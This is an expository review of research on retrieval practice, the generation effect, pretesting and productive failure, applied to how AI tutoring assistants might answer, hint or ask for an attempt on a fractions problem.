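# Retrieval practice and the generation effect as design constraints for AI reasoning assistants

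## What are retrieval practice and the generation effect?

Retrieval practice means studying material by recalling it from memory instead of rereading it. The generation effect is people's tendency to remember a word, an answer or a solution better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Experiments on recall as a way of learning go back at least to 1917, and the generation effect got its name in 1978. Both matter for the design of AI assistants because a user who is given a finished answer doesn't have to recall or produce it, and the memory benefit seems to depend on that step.

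Consider the problem (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The subtraction leaves 3/8, and multiplying that by 5/6 gives 15/48, or 5/16. Someone who types the problem into an AI assistant could meet any of four policies:

- Answer-first: the assistant replies at once that the answer is 5/16, usually with the steps.
- Attempt-first: the assistant asks for a try and gives no help until one arrives. Suppose the user subtracts the tops and the bottoms separately, gets 6/6, and submits 5/6. The assistant can now show the whole solution, including where the subtraction went wrong.
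- Hint-first: the assistant asks which denominator 7/8 and 1/2 could share, and if that fails it suggests writing 1/2 as 4/8. Each hint gives away more. The last may simply state 5/16, and builders of tutoring software call this a bottom-out hint.
- Answer-withholding: the assistant asks guiding questions but never states 5/16. It confirms the number once the user has reached it.

Some hints give away part of the answer. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, scores this as "answer leakage", which occurs when a tutor states part of the answer, an equivalent form of it, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive. For 2 × 12, even "20 + 4" counts. Under this rule, a tutor that mentions 3/8 has leaked, and one that suggests writing 1/2 as 4/8 probably has too. A tutor can still ask a question, point the student in the right direction or suggest breaking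 the problem into steps without leaking. A hint-first assistant is therefore designed to leak eventually if the user stays stuck.

A designer can combine attempt-first with one of the other three policies, because attempt-first sets what the user must do before getting help and the others set how much the assistant tells the user. For example, an assistant could require an attempt and then offer only hints.

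### Why the default matters

A reasoning assistant is an AI system that people consult to work through a question, whether to learn or to decide. A pupil might use one for fractions homework, and a cook might use one to work out 5/16 of an ingredient for tonight's dinner. These assistants usually give the answer first. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) describes most current generative tools as producing either a final answer or a large block of fluent text, without letting the student inspect each step.

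In the same work, researchers built a mathematics tutor for Chinese junior-high students facing the *Zhongkao*, the entrance exam for senior high school, and followed 12 of them for 12 days. Under time pressure, the students resisted Socratic dialogue (teaching by questions). They often looked at the final answer first, to check their own working or to decide whether the explanation was worth reading. The sample was small, but the point hardly needs a larger one. A pupil who has worked the fractions on paper and then looks up 5/16 has already produced an answer, and is using an answer-first assistant only as an answer key. The effect on memory depends on what the person did before the answer appeared, which the assistant often cannot see.

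### Producing, recalling and guessing

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave some students cards that read "rapid–f" and asked for a synonym beginning with that letter. Other students read "rapid–fast". The students who came up with "fast" themselves were better at recognizing it later. Giving the first letter made the comparison fair because it led nearly everyone to the word that the readers saw, rather than letting them pick words they already found memorable. The students produced "fast" from their general knowledge of English, without having studied it for the experiment.

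Retrieval practice means recalling material from an earlier study session. For example, a student reads a passage about sea otters, puts it away, and writes down whatever they remember. Psychologists call the advantage over restudying the testing effect, although the "test" need not be graded. In a typical modern experiment, reported by Gupta, Pan and Rickard (2026) in *Semantic relatedness and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, people studied word pairs, then either restudied them or tried to recall one word from the other and saw the correct answer afterwards. On a final test 24 hours later, they remembered more of the pairs they had practised recalling than of the pairs they had restudied. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* (2025) lists "retrieval-based learning" and "test-enhanced learning" as other names for retrieval practice.

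The pretesting effect is the improvement in memory that comes from guessing an answer before being taught it. The Psychonomic Society's *Pretesting improves learning but learners need a push to appreciate it*, an interview with researchers in the field, gives the example of guessing the capital of Canada before hearing that it is Ottawa. Someone who guesses Toronto and then learns the correct answer will typically remember Ottawa better than someone who just read it. Learners need to get the correct answer after guessing because otherwise they have only their mistake to remember.

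Generating and recalling are easy to confuse, since both end with a person supplying a missing word. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (2018) points out one difference, the order of events. Testing-effect experiments compare studying and then being tested with studying twice, while generation experiments compare generating with reading from the start. Karpicke and Zaromb (2010), in *Retrieval mode distinguishes the testing effect from the generation effect*, showed that order is not the only difference. All their participants first saw a list of words that included "love". Later, two groups saw the clue "heart – l_v_". One group was told to write the first fitting word that came to mind, the other to recall a word from the list. The researchers chose clues that people could complete about equally often under either instruction, but the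 group that had tried to recall remembered more of the words at the end. Deliberately trying to recall a word therefore appears to help memory more than just producing it.

The fractions problem can involve all three. A user who learned to subtract fractions last month recalls the rule (retrieval practice) and uses it to produce a number nobody has shown them (generation). A user who has never met the rule can only guess, which is closer to pretesting. Users told to try first may therefore do different mental work, and good evidence for one effect is not necessarily evidence for the others. All of these experiments also differ from the homework, where remembering "5/16" is of almost no use. The pupil needs to apply the method to fractions that look different, which psychologists call transfer.

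### Performance during practice and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance from learning. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or right after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember and use the material later, in other settings. Performance is the obvious measure for judging the four policies, but it is misleading because performance and learning can move in opposite directions.

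The standard demonstration is Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). In it, 120 students read two short passages, then reread one and wrote down what they could recall of the other, without being corrected. They took a final recall test after one of three delays.

| Delay before the final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after practising recall | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
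| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% | 0.52 in favour of rereading |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% | 0.95 in favour of recall |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% | 0.83 in favour of recall |

If the experiment had ended after five minutes, its results would have favoured rereading. The students also overestimated rereading. In a second experiment, those who read a passage in all four study periods were more confident of remembering it a week later than those who read it in one period and practised recall in the other three, but they remembered less.

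Outside help can cause the same reversal. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1968 experiment in which people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided learners did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided learners were ahead, and the guided ones had retained no more than people who had only watched. Guiding someone's hand is very different from explaining a subtraction, so this experiment is an analogy for an answer-first assistant, not evidence about one.

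In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) use two quantities to explain why practice that goes well can teach less. Retrieval strength is how easily a memory comes to mind now, and it alone determines current performance. Storage strength is how firmly the memory connects with other knowledge, and it slows forgetting and speeds relearning. On their account, further practice adds little storage strength when the material is already fully accessible. A user with the worked solution to (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 on the screen is in that position and may remember little of it later. Researchers can't observe storage strength directly and infer it from later tests, so the theory organizes results like those in the table more than it independently confirms them.

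Learners also judge their own learning poorly. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 84% of students named rereading among their study strategies and 11% named retrieval practice. In another study, people who had just studied word pairs predicted the same recall whether the test would come immediately, in a day or in a week, but their actual recall fell steeply with the delay. Satisfaction ratings and users' own sense of how much they have learned therefore cannot establish which response policy teaches best.

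### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice down but improve later memory. These include spreading study sessions out, mixing topics instead of finishing one at a time, varying the conditions of practice, using tests in place of presentations, and generating answers.

In the encyclopedia entry *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016), Bjork writes that many, perhaps most, of the difficulties one could create for learners are undesirable, so he is not making a general case for less helpful assistants. Having to generate something helps only if the learner is equipped, "by virtue of prior knowledge and current cues", to succeed. This condition is central to the theory, because without it the label "desirable" would be nearly circular, applying to any difficulty that turned out to help. The condition lets us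 predict that asking for a common denominator should benefit a pupil who half remembers the rule and waste the time of one who has never seen it.

The pretesting effect is hard to reconcile with that condition, because people who guessed wrong about Canada learned more even though their attempts failed. A failed guess at a single fact, corrected seconds later, may affect learning differently from a failed attempt at a procedure with several steps. This question matters a lot for an attempt-first assistant, which will collect many wrong attempts.

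### How to read the experiments

A randomized trial assigns treatments by chance. If pupils could choose between a hinting tutor and an answering one, the keener pupils might choose hints, and their better marks would be weak evidence about the tutor. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody measured.

The conclusions a study supports depend on what its control group did. Roediger and Karpicke had students reread the whole passage in the comparison condition. A test exposes students to the material again, so without the rereading, any benefit of testing could have come from the second exposure rather than from retrieval. Trials of AI tutors raise the same issue. If students with a hint-first tutor do better than students with no tutor, the tutor may be useful, but the result doesn't show whether hints are better than answers. Testing that requires a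 control group that uses an answer-first assistant.

An effect size puts a difference on a common scale. The simplest version, d, is

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. The table above shows why this is worth calculating. The gap between the two ways of studying was 14 percentage points after two days and 14 again after a week, yet d was 0.95 and then 0.83, because the scores were more spread out after a week. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.83 means that the average result after practising recall beats about 80% of the results after rereading. A d of 0.2 would beat about 58%, and a d of 0 exactly half. Some papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples, or write "SD" after the number.

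Effect sizes from different kinds of study are hard to compare directly, even on a common scale. Few other influences affect scores on a laboratory test of one short passage, taken by students at one university. Scores on an end-of-term exam vary more because they also reflect years of prior schooling, so the same real gain produces a smaller effect size. An effect of 0.2 on such an exam could therefore matter more than an effect of 0.8 on a word list.

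The best measure of learning is a delayed unaided test, which people take days or weeks after practice and without the AI. A test with the assistant still open measures the person and the assistant together. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, an unaided test five minutes after practice would have made the method that led to worse recall later look better. Unaided performance isn't the right goal for every user, though. The cook wants 5/16 and may never need it again, so a policy that raises scores next week but takes ten minutes tonight makes the assistant a worse product for the cook.

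For people who want to learn, or who will one day have to judge such answers for themselves, two questions matter. The first is which memory findings should carry over from word lists and short passages to someone consulting a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chat assistants. The second is what happened in randomized trials of AI tutors that hint first, withhold the answer or ask for an attempt. The two questions could have different answers, because a real laboratory benefit can disappear in a trial if pupils get the solution from another browser tab.

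## How much does producing an answer oneself improve memory?

Across four decades of experiments, people remembered about 58% of what they had produced themselves and 48% of what they had only read. These averages come from *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 310 experiments from 126 articles. The ten-point gain also includes memory for incidental details, such as where a word appeared. For the items alone, the gain is about 12 points. This is a worthwhile gain for a few seconds of thought, but it varies a lot with the material and the design of the experiment. Practising recall often improves memory more, at least when the test comes days later.

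### Generating words and numbers

Slamecka and Graf established the effect with five small experiments. In the first, 24 students worked through 100 cards on which the second word followed from the first by a rule: it was an associate, a member of the same category, an opposite, a synonym (rapid–fast) or a rhyme (save–cave). Readers and generators both said the two words aloud, so they spoke the answer equally often. When the students later picked the second words out of sets of three, the generators were more accurate and more confident about their correct choices. The size of the advantage did not depend reliably on the rule, and even rhymes were enough to produce it.

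In later experiments, the effect appeared whether or not the researchers had warned the students about a memory test, so it doesn't require deliberate memorizing. The researchers also tested recognition of the first word on each card, which everybody had read. Generating the second word didn't improve recognition of the first, which makes it less likely that generating just makes people attend more closely to the whole card. In the last experiment, which used recall and five rounds of practice, students remembered 68% of the rhymes they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

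Other researchers have since varied nearly every part of this procedure, and a 2007 meta-analysis by Bertsch and colleagues found the effect robust. The table gives some of the estimates from McCurdy and colleagues, with differences calculated before rounding. Only the two rows on delay include memory for incidental details.

| Condition | Remembered after reading | Remembered after generating | Difference in points |
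|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 47% | 60% | 13 |
| Numbers | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Nonwords, such as "dand" | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| Same people read and generate | 46% | 60% | 14 |
| Separate groups read and generate | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| Immediate test | 48% | 58% | 10 |
| Test after more than a day | 44% | 61% | 16 |

The result for numbers is closest to the fractions problem, because most of those experiments had people work out a calculation instead of reading the result. But they measured memory for the number, not skill at calculating. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* comes nearer to skill. It compares generating with reading for multiplication answers and invented vocabulary, and attributes the advantage of generating to practising mental steps that people can use again at the test. On this account, a pupil rehearses subtraction by working out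 7/8 minus 1/2, but not by reading the answer "3/8".

The gain is half as large when one group reads the items and another generates them. People who do both in one session can give extra attention to the items they generate, at the expense of those they read. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) argued from their own experiments that such designs inflate the apparent benefit for a similar reason. The seven-point figure from separate groups seems the better guide for choosing between AI assistants, because someone who uses an attempt-first assistant all evening isn't dividing their attention between generated and supplied answers.

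Small studies also tended to find larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. When McCurdy and colleagues extrapolated to a study of unlimited size, the overall gain fell from 10 points to 8. They did not think publication bias affected their results much. The larger gain after more than a day is encouraging if the goal is lasting memory, but it is based on about 40 comparisons, while the gain on immediate tests is based on about 700.

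The same researchers looked at how tightly the prompt limits the answer. A tight prompt gives a rule, a clue and some letters ("an opposite: open–cl___"), and a loose one gives only the clue. People remembered 64% of the words they produced under loose prompts and 53% under tight ones. The difference appeared in recall tests but not in recognition tests. I would be wary of using this finding to argue against detailed hints from an assistant, even though a hint that supplies most of the answer leaves the user little to generate. People with a loose prompt can pick words they already find memorable, which Slamecka and Graf tried to prevent by supplying first letters. The fractions problem has one right answer however loosely an assistant asks for it, so the user can't choose a more memorable one.

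### Trying to recall is more effective than just producing

The "heart – l_v_" experiment by Karpicke and Zaromb also had a third group, which read the complete pairs. Each group had 20 people. Generating a word, by writing the first one that came to mind, made almost no difference compared with reading. The generating group later recalled 28% of the words and the readers 27%, while those who had tried to recall the earlier list remembered 38%. In a second experiment, each person read half of the words and filled the gaps in the other half. Generating led to 32% recall, compared with 22% for reading and 40% for trying to recall the earlier list.

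One explanation for the missing effect is that generating a word draws attention to the word itself and away from its place in the list. When the researchers asked people to put the words back in order, readers placed 56% of them correctly, compared with 26% for people who had generated them and 27% for people who had recalled them. People use the order of a list to help them remember its words in a free recall test, so a group that only generates remembers the individual words better but has a weaker memory of the order to help retrieve them. Recalling disrupted memory for order just as much, but it strengthened memory for the individual words enough to make up for it. It is unclear how much this matters for a worked solution, where a learner can partly reconstruct the order because each step follows from the one before.

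### Recall against rereading and concept mapping

In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, students who reread a passage scored six points higher after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but the recall group scored 14 points higher after a week. In their second experiment, 180 students each spent four periods on a passage, with a different mix of reading and recall in each of three groups, and nobody corrected what they recalled.

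| Use of the four periods | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week | Share forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of reading | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 52% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 28% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 14% |

The order of the three methods reverses between the two tests. The share forgotten is calculated from the two test scores, which came from different students. Most of the gain after a week came with a single recall period. Replacing two more reading periods with recall added only five points, which could be chance with 30 students in each group. For people using an AI assistant, this suggests that one real attempt at recall may be much better than none, and that further attempts may add less.

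Students remembered more after recalling the material than after rereading it, even though recall re-exposed them to less of it. Roediger and Karpicke point out in *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (2018) that rereading exposes students to all of the material again, whereas a test exposes them only to what they can recall, about 70% in these experiments.

The reversal resembles the spacing effect, in which repetitions packed closely together raise scores on an immediate test, but the same repetitions spread over time give better memory later. Spacing and testing are easy to combine. For example, asking a student today about last week's fractions does both.

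Rereading is a weak comparison, though. *Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping* (Karpicke and Blunt, 2011) compared recall with concept mapping, a more demanding way of studying in which students diagram the ideas in a text and the links between them. Eighty students in four groups read a passage about sea otters, and three of the groups then continued studying it. All the students predicted how much they would remember in a week, and took a short-answer test a week later.

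| Method | Study time | Predicted memory | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read once | 5 minutes | 68% | 27% |
| Read in four periods | 20 minutes | 79% | 49% |
| Read, then draw a concept map with the text at hand | 30 minutes | 68% | 45% |
| Read, recall, reread, recall again | 30 minutes | 58% | 67% |

The difference between the recall and mapping groups is very large (d = 1.50), and both groups studied for the same amount of time. The comparison with repeated reading is less fair because the readers had ten minutes less. The recall group also reread the passage between its two attempts, so its score reflects both recall and a chance to review what it had missed.

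In a second experiment, 120 students used mapping for one text and recall for another. A week later, those given short-answer questions scored 54% on the text they had mapped and 73% on the one they had recalled. The others had to draw concept maps from memory, which ought to have favoured mapping, but they scored 28% on the text they had mapped and 44% on the one they had recalled.

Mintzes and colleagues objected that the students had too little training in concept mapping, that a week was too short a delay, and that the laboratory result might not hold in classrooms. In their *Response to Comment on "Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning"* (2011), Karpicke and Blunt quoted earlier papers in which the critics had described mapping as quick and easy to learn. They also cited randomized classroom experiments on retrieval practice, and could find no controlled experiment showing that long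 training makes mapping work better. They agreed that students could draw concept maps from memory, which would make mapping a form of retrieval practice. The experiment therefore compared open-book with closed-book study as much as it compared diagrams with recall. That makes it more relevant to AI assistants, because a user who can still see the explanation is studying with the book open, however actively they work with it.

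The predictions were almost the reverse of the results. The recall group expected to remember the least but scored the highest, and it was the only group to underestimate itself. Predictions about "the material" aren't quite comparable with scores on particular questions, and only the repeated readers' predictions differed reliably from the others. But Roediger and Karpicke also found misplaced confidence in rereading, with average ratings of 4.8 out of 7 after four periods of reading and 4.0 after three of recall. A likely reason is that a passage feels familiar after several readings, while trying to recall it exposes gaps in memory. Users whose assistant makes them recall things may well feel that they have learned less.

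### Feedback, delay and success on the first attempt

The broader literature supports a benefit of recall, though a smaller one than the d of 1.50 for recall over mapping. *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) pooled experiments that compared recall with restudy. The average benefit of recall was g = 0.50, as reported in *Testing Effects for Self-Generated Versus Experimenter-Provided Questions* (Myers, Hausman and Rhodes, 2023). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised recall did better than about 69% of those who restudied.

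Retrieval practice is harder to test in classrooms, because students also study at home and forget for reasons experimenters don't control. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) combined 222 independent studies, covering 48,478 students, and found that quizzes improved learning in classrooms too.

Adesope and colleagues published another large meta-analysis in 2017. The Learning Scientists' summary, *New Meta-analysis of 217 Retrieval Practice Studies*, reports that the benefit was larger when the final test came more than a day after practice, and that feedback added only slightly to it. Karpicke's 2025 review still refers readers to Rowland and to Adesope and colleagues for large parts of the literature. But researchers published more papers on the subject between 2016 and 2023 than in the 25 years before, so both meta-analyses leave out much of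 the evidence that now exists.

Feedback may have played a small role because most learners in those studies recalled most items, and learners would seem to need feedback most when they can't recall an answer. Rowland considers a "bifurcation" model a workable description of the results. In this model, restudying slightly strengthens every memory, while a test without feedback greatly strengthens the memories the person recalls and leaves the others unchanged.

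Suppose a student is tested on 100 facts without feedback and recalls 70. Five minutes later, even weak memories are still accessible, so a student who restudied all 100 would score higher. After a week, the weak memories have faded, and the tested student scores higher because the 70 recalled facts are still strong. If the tested student had recalled only 20 facts, testing might never produce a higher score than restudying.

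In Karpicke and Zaromb's first experiment, people in the recall group later remembered just under half of the words they had completed and about one in ten of those they hadn't. Some of that gap must come from the words themselves, because an easy word is easier to recall both times. Still, an assistant that asks for an attempt and never gives the answer is relying on the user to succeed. Separate experiments test the effect of a failed attempt followed by the answer.

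The benefit also depends on what the questions cover. Myers and colleagues had students write their own questions about a passage and later answer them from memory. These students did no better on the final test than students who reread the passage or answered the researchers' questions, and they tended to do worse. Their questions often missed the material on the test. Choosing good questions may therefore be one of the more useful things an assistant can do for someone studying alone.

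### Why does it help?

The most intuitive explanation is that producing an answer takes more mental work than reading one, and the work strengthens the memory. If so, harder production should help more. Rowland found that it did in one respect, since initial tests that required recall gave larger benefits than tests that required only recognition. But when McCurdy and colleagues examined studies that had deliberately varied the difficulty of the generation task, the gains were 18 points for easy tasks and 17 for hard ones. This doesn't rule out effort, because each study defined "hard" in its own way, but it suggests that making an assistant more laborious to use won't by itself improve memory.

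Another explanation is elaboration, which holds that searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, and these later help people recall it. If so, other ways of connecting ideas should work about as well, but concept mapping, which consists almost entirely of connecting ideas, did much worse than recall. Rowland's meta-analysis also found only limited support for this explanation.

Karpicke and Blunt prefer an explanation based on retrieval cues, the features of a question that bring an answer to mind. Each successful recall ties the cue more specifically to the right answer and less to competing ones. For a pupil subtracting fractions, two different denominators would come to suggest "find a common denominator" more strongly than "subtract the tops and the bottoms". This account predicts that recall helps most where plausible wrong answers compete with the right one.

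On a context account, someone who deliberately recalls a word also recalls something about when and where they met it, and the memory then includes both that occasion and the new one. That would explain why trying to recall "love" helped more than producing it from the same clue, and Rowland suggests that future theories should take such effects into account. But a context account can't explain the ordinary generation effect, because Slamecka and Graf's students had no earlier occasion to think back to.

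Hirshman and Bjork proposed that the generation effect has two factors, with generating a word strengthening both the memory of the word itself and its link to the clue. Their evidence was that the size of the effect differed between recall with and without clues, in a pattern that no single factor could produce. The theory predicts gains on several kinds of memory test. McCurdy and colleagues found such gains, with 14 points for recognition, 13 for recall with clues and 10 for free recall. Those results are consistent with the two proposed factors but don't exclude other combinations.

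The explanations imply different ways for an assistant to ask for an attempt. If effort matters, any demanding question will work, but if context matters, "How did you handle different denominators last time?" should work better than "What do you think the answer is?", at least for a user who has seen the method before. None of these experiments compared the two wordings.

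## Does trying first help when the attempt fails?

In most experiments, trying first helps even when the attempt fails, provided that people see the correct answer afterwards. The evidence is good for facts and word pairs, but the gain is mostly limited to what the person guessed about. The evidence for problems with several steps comes from classroom research on productive failure and is more disputed.

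### Questions that nobody could answer

An ordinary test is a poor way to find out whether failing helps, because people tend to get the harder questions wrong. Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, avoided this problem by asking about invented facts, such as the name of the treaty that ended the "Calumet War". People saw 10 questions together with their answers for five seconds each. For another 10, they had eight seconds to guess and then saw the answer for five. Nobody guessed any answer correctly, but people later remembered more of the answers they had tried to guess than of those they had only been shown.

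In that experiment, guessing also gave people eight more seconds with each question. The researchers removed this extra time in experiments with loosely related words. People saw "whale", spent eight seconds guessing a word that might go with it, and then saw "whale–mammal" for five seconds. They studied other pairs for the full 13 seconds. About 97% of the guesses were wrong. The researchers excluded the pairs people guessed correctly, which probably made guessing look less helpful because those pairs were the easiest. Recall was still about 10 percent better after guessing, according to Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong*, and the benefit remained about 38 hours later.

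A question asked before a longer text may also help by pointing readers to the parts that matter. Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009), in *The Pretesting Effect*, ran five experiments to separate this benefit from that of the attempt itself. Students read a two-page essay about a painter who lost all colour vision after a car accident. One group first spent two minutes trying to answer five questions about the essay, mostly without success, and then read for eight minutes. The other group read for all ten minutes. In four of the experiments, the researchers also put the key material in italics or bold for both groups. The table leaves out any question that a student in the pretest group had answered correctly at the start.

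| Marking in the text | Final test | Correct after a failed pretest | Correct after longer reading | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate | 75% | 56% | 1.1 |
| Key sentences in italics | Immediate | 71% | 54% | 0.61 |
| Key words in bold | Immediate | 82% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Key words in bold | One week later | 55% | 45% | 0.45 |
| Key phrases in italics | Immediate | 90% | 63% | 1.1 |

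The first experiment assigned students to groups by where they sat, so it wasn't properly randomized, but the later experiments had similar results. The one-week result is the most relevant to lasting learning, and it is also the smallest. *The Pretesting Effect Comes to Full Fruition After Prolonged Retention Interval* (Kliegl, Bartl and Bäuml, 2022) compared delays of one minute, 30 minutes and one week within one experiment and found the largest benefit after a week, so the small one-week result here doesn't mean the benefit fades.

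Highlighting is a fairly weak way to show students what to look for, so the last of the five experiments added a third group. These students spent the two minutes memorizing the questions, blanks included, supposedly so that they could test someone else. They later scored 78%, compared with 63% for those who only read and 90% for those who tried to answer. By these figures, knowing the questions added about 15 points and trying to answer them added another 12. The split is rough, since each group had only about 25 students and some of those memorizing the questions may have tried to answer them anyway. Still, it suggests that an assistant could give users part of the benefit by telling them what to look for before it explains something.

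### Why would a wrong guess help?

On one account, the guess becomes a link to the right answer. Someone who guesses "ocean" for "whale" and then sees the correct answer, "mammal", may later remember "ocean" and, through it, "mammal". Psychologists call such a link a mediator. This account works well for word pairs, but it is harder to say what the mediator would be when a person learns from a long explanation.

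Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) favour a different account, in which searching for an answer activates a set of related words in memory. The right answer is often among them even if the person doesn't pick it, and it is easier to learn while it is active. If so, guessing should help only when the question and the answer are related, and the answer should come soon after the guess. Experiments on word pairs have supported both predictions. Guessing helps people learn a pair like "doctor–nurse" but often not "door–shoe", at least when they later have to recall the word. Guessing the meaning of a foreign word usually doesn't improve recall either, though it has improved performance on multiple-choice tests. An English speaker asked what the Basque word *urmael* means has nothing in memory that leads to "pond".

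A third account attributes the benefit to how learners direct their attention after guessing. Lewis and Mensink tracked readers' eyes in 2012 and found that those who had tried to answer questions usually spent more time rereading the relevant sentences. Sana and Carpenter proposed in 2023 that a question opens an "attentional window" in which learners search for the answer, take in other material along the way, and relax once they find it. As this predicts, asking questions improved learning of other material more when that material came before the answer than when it came after. An assistant that opens its reply with the corrected answer might therefore reduce the user's attention to the explanation that follows.

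These accounts are compatible, and different ones may apply to different materials. The activation of related words can't easily explain a benefit when the answer arrives the next day, but a reader who remembers the question can still look out for the answer. All three accounts treat a wrong guess as useful preparation. The older worry is that people will remember their mistakes. Butterfield and Metcalfe partly eased that worry in 2001, when they found that people are especially likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence. A pupil who is sure that 7/8 − 1/2 equals 6/6 may therefore be easier to correct than expected, although those experiments were not about arithmetic.

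### Material that nobody asked about

Trying a pretest question about one fact seldom helps people learn other facts. In the first experiment by Richland and colleagues, students who took a pretest later got 75% of the questions they had tried before and 50% of the new ones. Their score on the new questions was no better than that of students who had only read. In one of the other four experiments, the gain on new questions was close to reliable. Studies of videos and other texts have had similarly mixed results. In a 2016 study by Little and Bjork, however, multiple-choice pretests did help with related questions. The wrong options on the pretest, such as the names of other geysers in Yellowstone, were the right answers to the related questions, so people had already considered them.

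Using what one has read is harder than remembering it. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found that pretests did not improve students' ability to draw inferences from a text. St. Hilaire and colleagues (2019) found that pretests did improve inference, but only when the questions called for inferences and students had to look for the answers as they read. A study by Sana, Yan and colleagues, in which people learned when to use each of three statistical tests, is more encouraging for the fractions pupil. Those who tried four practice questions before studying the examples were better at choosing the right test for new scenarios, even compared with people who had studied the same questions with the answers supplied. The final assessment came only five minutes later, though.

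The few results from real courses are mostly positive. Soderstrom and Bjork gave short multiple-choice pretests before some lectures in a ten-week psychology course, and on the final exam students did 8 to 9 percent better on the pretested content, including on questions that were related but not identical to those in the pretests. Carpenter and colleagues found that asking a single question before a lecture helped at the end of the class, but the advantage was no longer reliable a week later. In an online climate course, Janelli and Lipnevich found that students who had to take pretests were more likely to drop out. Those who stayed did better on the exams than students without pretests, but this may partly be because weaker students had left. An assistant is easier to abandon than a course, so some users will probably leave if it requires them to try first.

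### How long do people need to try?

A few seconds of trying to recall a fact seem to be enough to help people learn it. Vaughn, Hausman and Kornell (2016), in *Retrieval attempts enhance learning regardless of time spent trying to retrieve*, gave people 60 general-knowledge statements, such as one about the country where dominoes were invented. For a quarter of the statements, the answer was visible from the start. For the rest, people had 5, 10 or 30 seconds to type an answer before the correct one appeared. They didn't know how long they would get, so they had no reason to try less hard at first on the longer trials.

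On a test two days later, people remembered 64% of the answers they had tried to produce and 56% of those they had only read. Whether they had tried for 5 seconds or 30 made no reliable difference. With more time, they got more answers right during practice, so they had kept trying past the first five seconds, but those extra correct answers didn't lead to better memory later.

In another experiment, people marked which answers they hadn't known beforehand. They had guessed these correctly only about 1% of the time.

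| Time spent trying | Later recall of answers people hadn't known |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 5 seconds | 80% |
| 10 seconds | 84% |
| 30 seconds | 81% |

Some of these people may have realized at once that they had no idea and stopped thinking. The researchers therefore switched to word puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with three others, such as "false" for "teeth, arrest, start". More thinking can always help with these puzzles, and people tend to keep trying. Trying first raised later recall from 46% to 65%, but again it didn't matter how long they tried.

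People did remember slightly more when they saw the answer for seven seconds rather than two. Vaughn and colleagues advise learners who can't recall something within a few seconds to stop searching and spend the time on the answer. This advice is sensible for an assistant that quizzes people on facts, but it doesn't apply directly to a problem like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A pupil can barely read the problem in five seconds, and one who hasn't started the subtraction hasn't had a chance to make an informative mistake.

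### Productive failure

Productive failure, a method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, applies the same idea to whole concepts. Take a class that knows about averages but has never heard of the standard deviation. The lesson runs roughly as follows:

1. The teacher hands out the yearly scores of several athletes and asks who is the most consistent. Students can make a start with what they already know, but they haven't learned the standard method.
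2. They invent as many measures of consistency as they can, alone or in groups. Some take the gap between the best and the worst year, and others add up the changes from one year to the next. The teacher encourages them but doesn't supply the method.
3. The teacher explains the standard deviation, often by comparing it with the students' own measures. The gap between best and worst, for example, ignores all the years in between.
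4. Students practise the standard method on further problems.

The "failure" is that students rarely find the standard method in step 2. They may still learn what a good measure has to do and where their own fell short. This resembles the attention account of pretesting, but students now know which features of a method to look for, whereas after a pretest they only look for a fact.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur used 166 comparisons from 53 studies to compare problem-solving before instruction with instruction first. Students who tried problems first did better by g = 0.36, which means the average student in that group outperformed about 64% of those who were taught first. Estimates ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 when lessons closely followed the principles of productive failure. The advantage also varied with students' school grade, the length of the teaching and whether the study was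 a true experiment. Results leaned towards instruction first for children in grades two to five and for general skills that aren't specific to one subject.

Sinha and Kapur also estimated an effect of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. Such corrections normally make an effect smaller, so the uncorrected 0.36 is the safer estimate. Even the comparisons behind that estimate are worth checking closely, because the method's inventor co-wrote the analysis.

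Researchers who favour explicit instruction object more specifically that the two groups often differ in more than the order of events. Because a teacher can discuss students' failed solutions only after they have produced some, the productive-failure group in a typical classroom trial might get a lesson built around instructive mistakes while the other group gets an ordinary lecture. If the first group learns more, the better lesson could be the reason, and a teacher could give that lesson without making anyone struggle beforehand. Pooling many such trials doesn't solve the problem, because any bias they share remains in the average.

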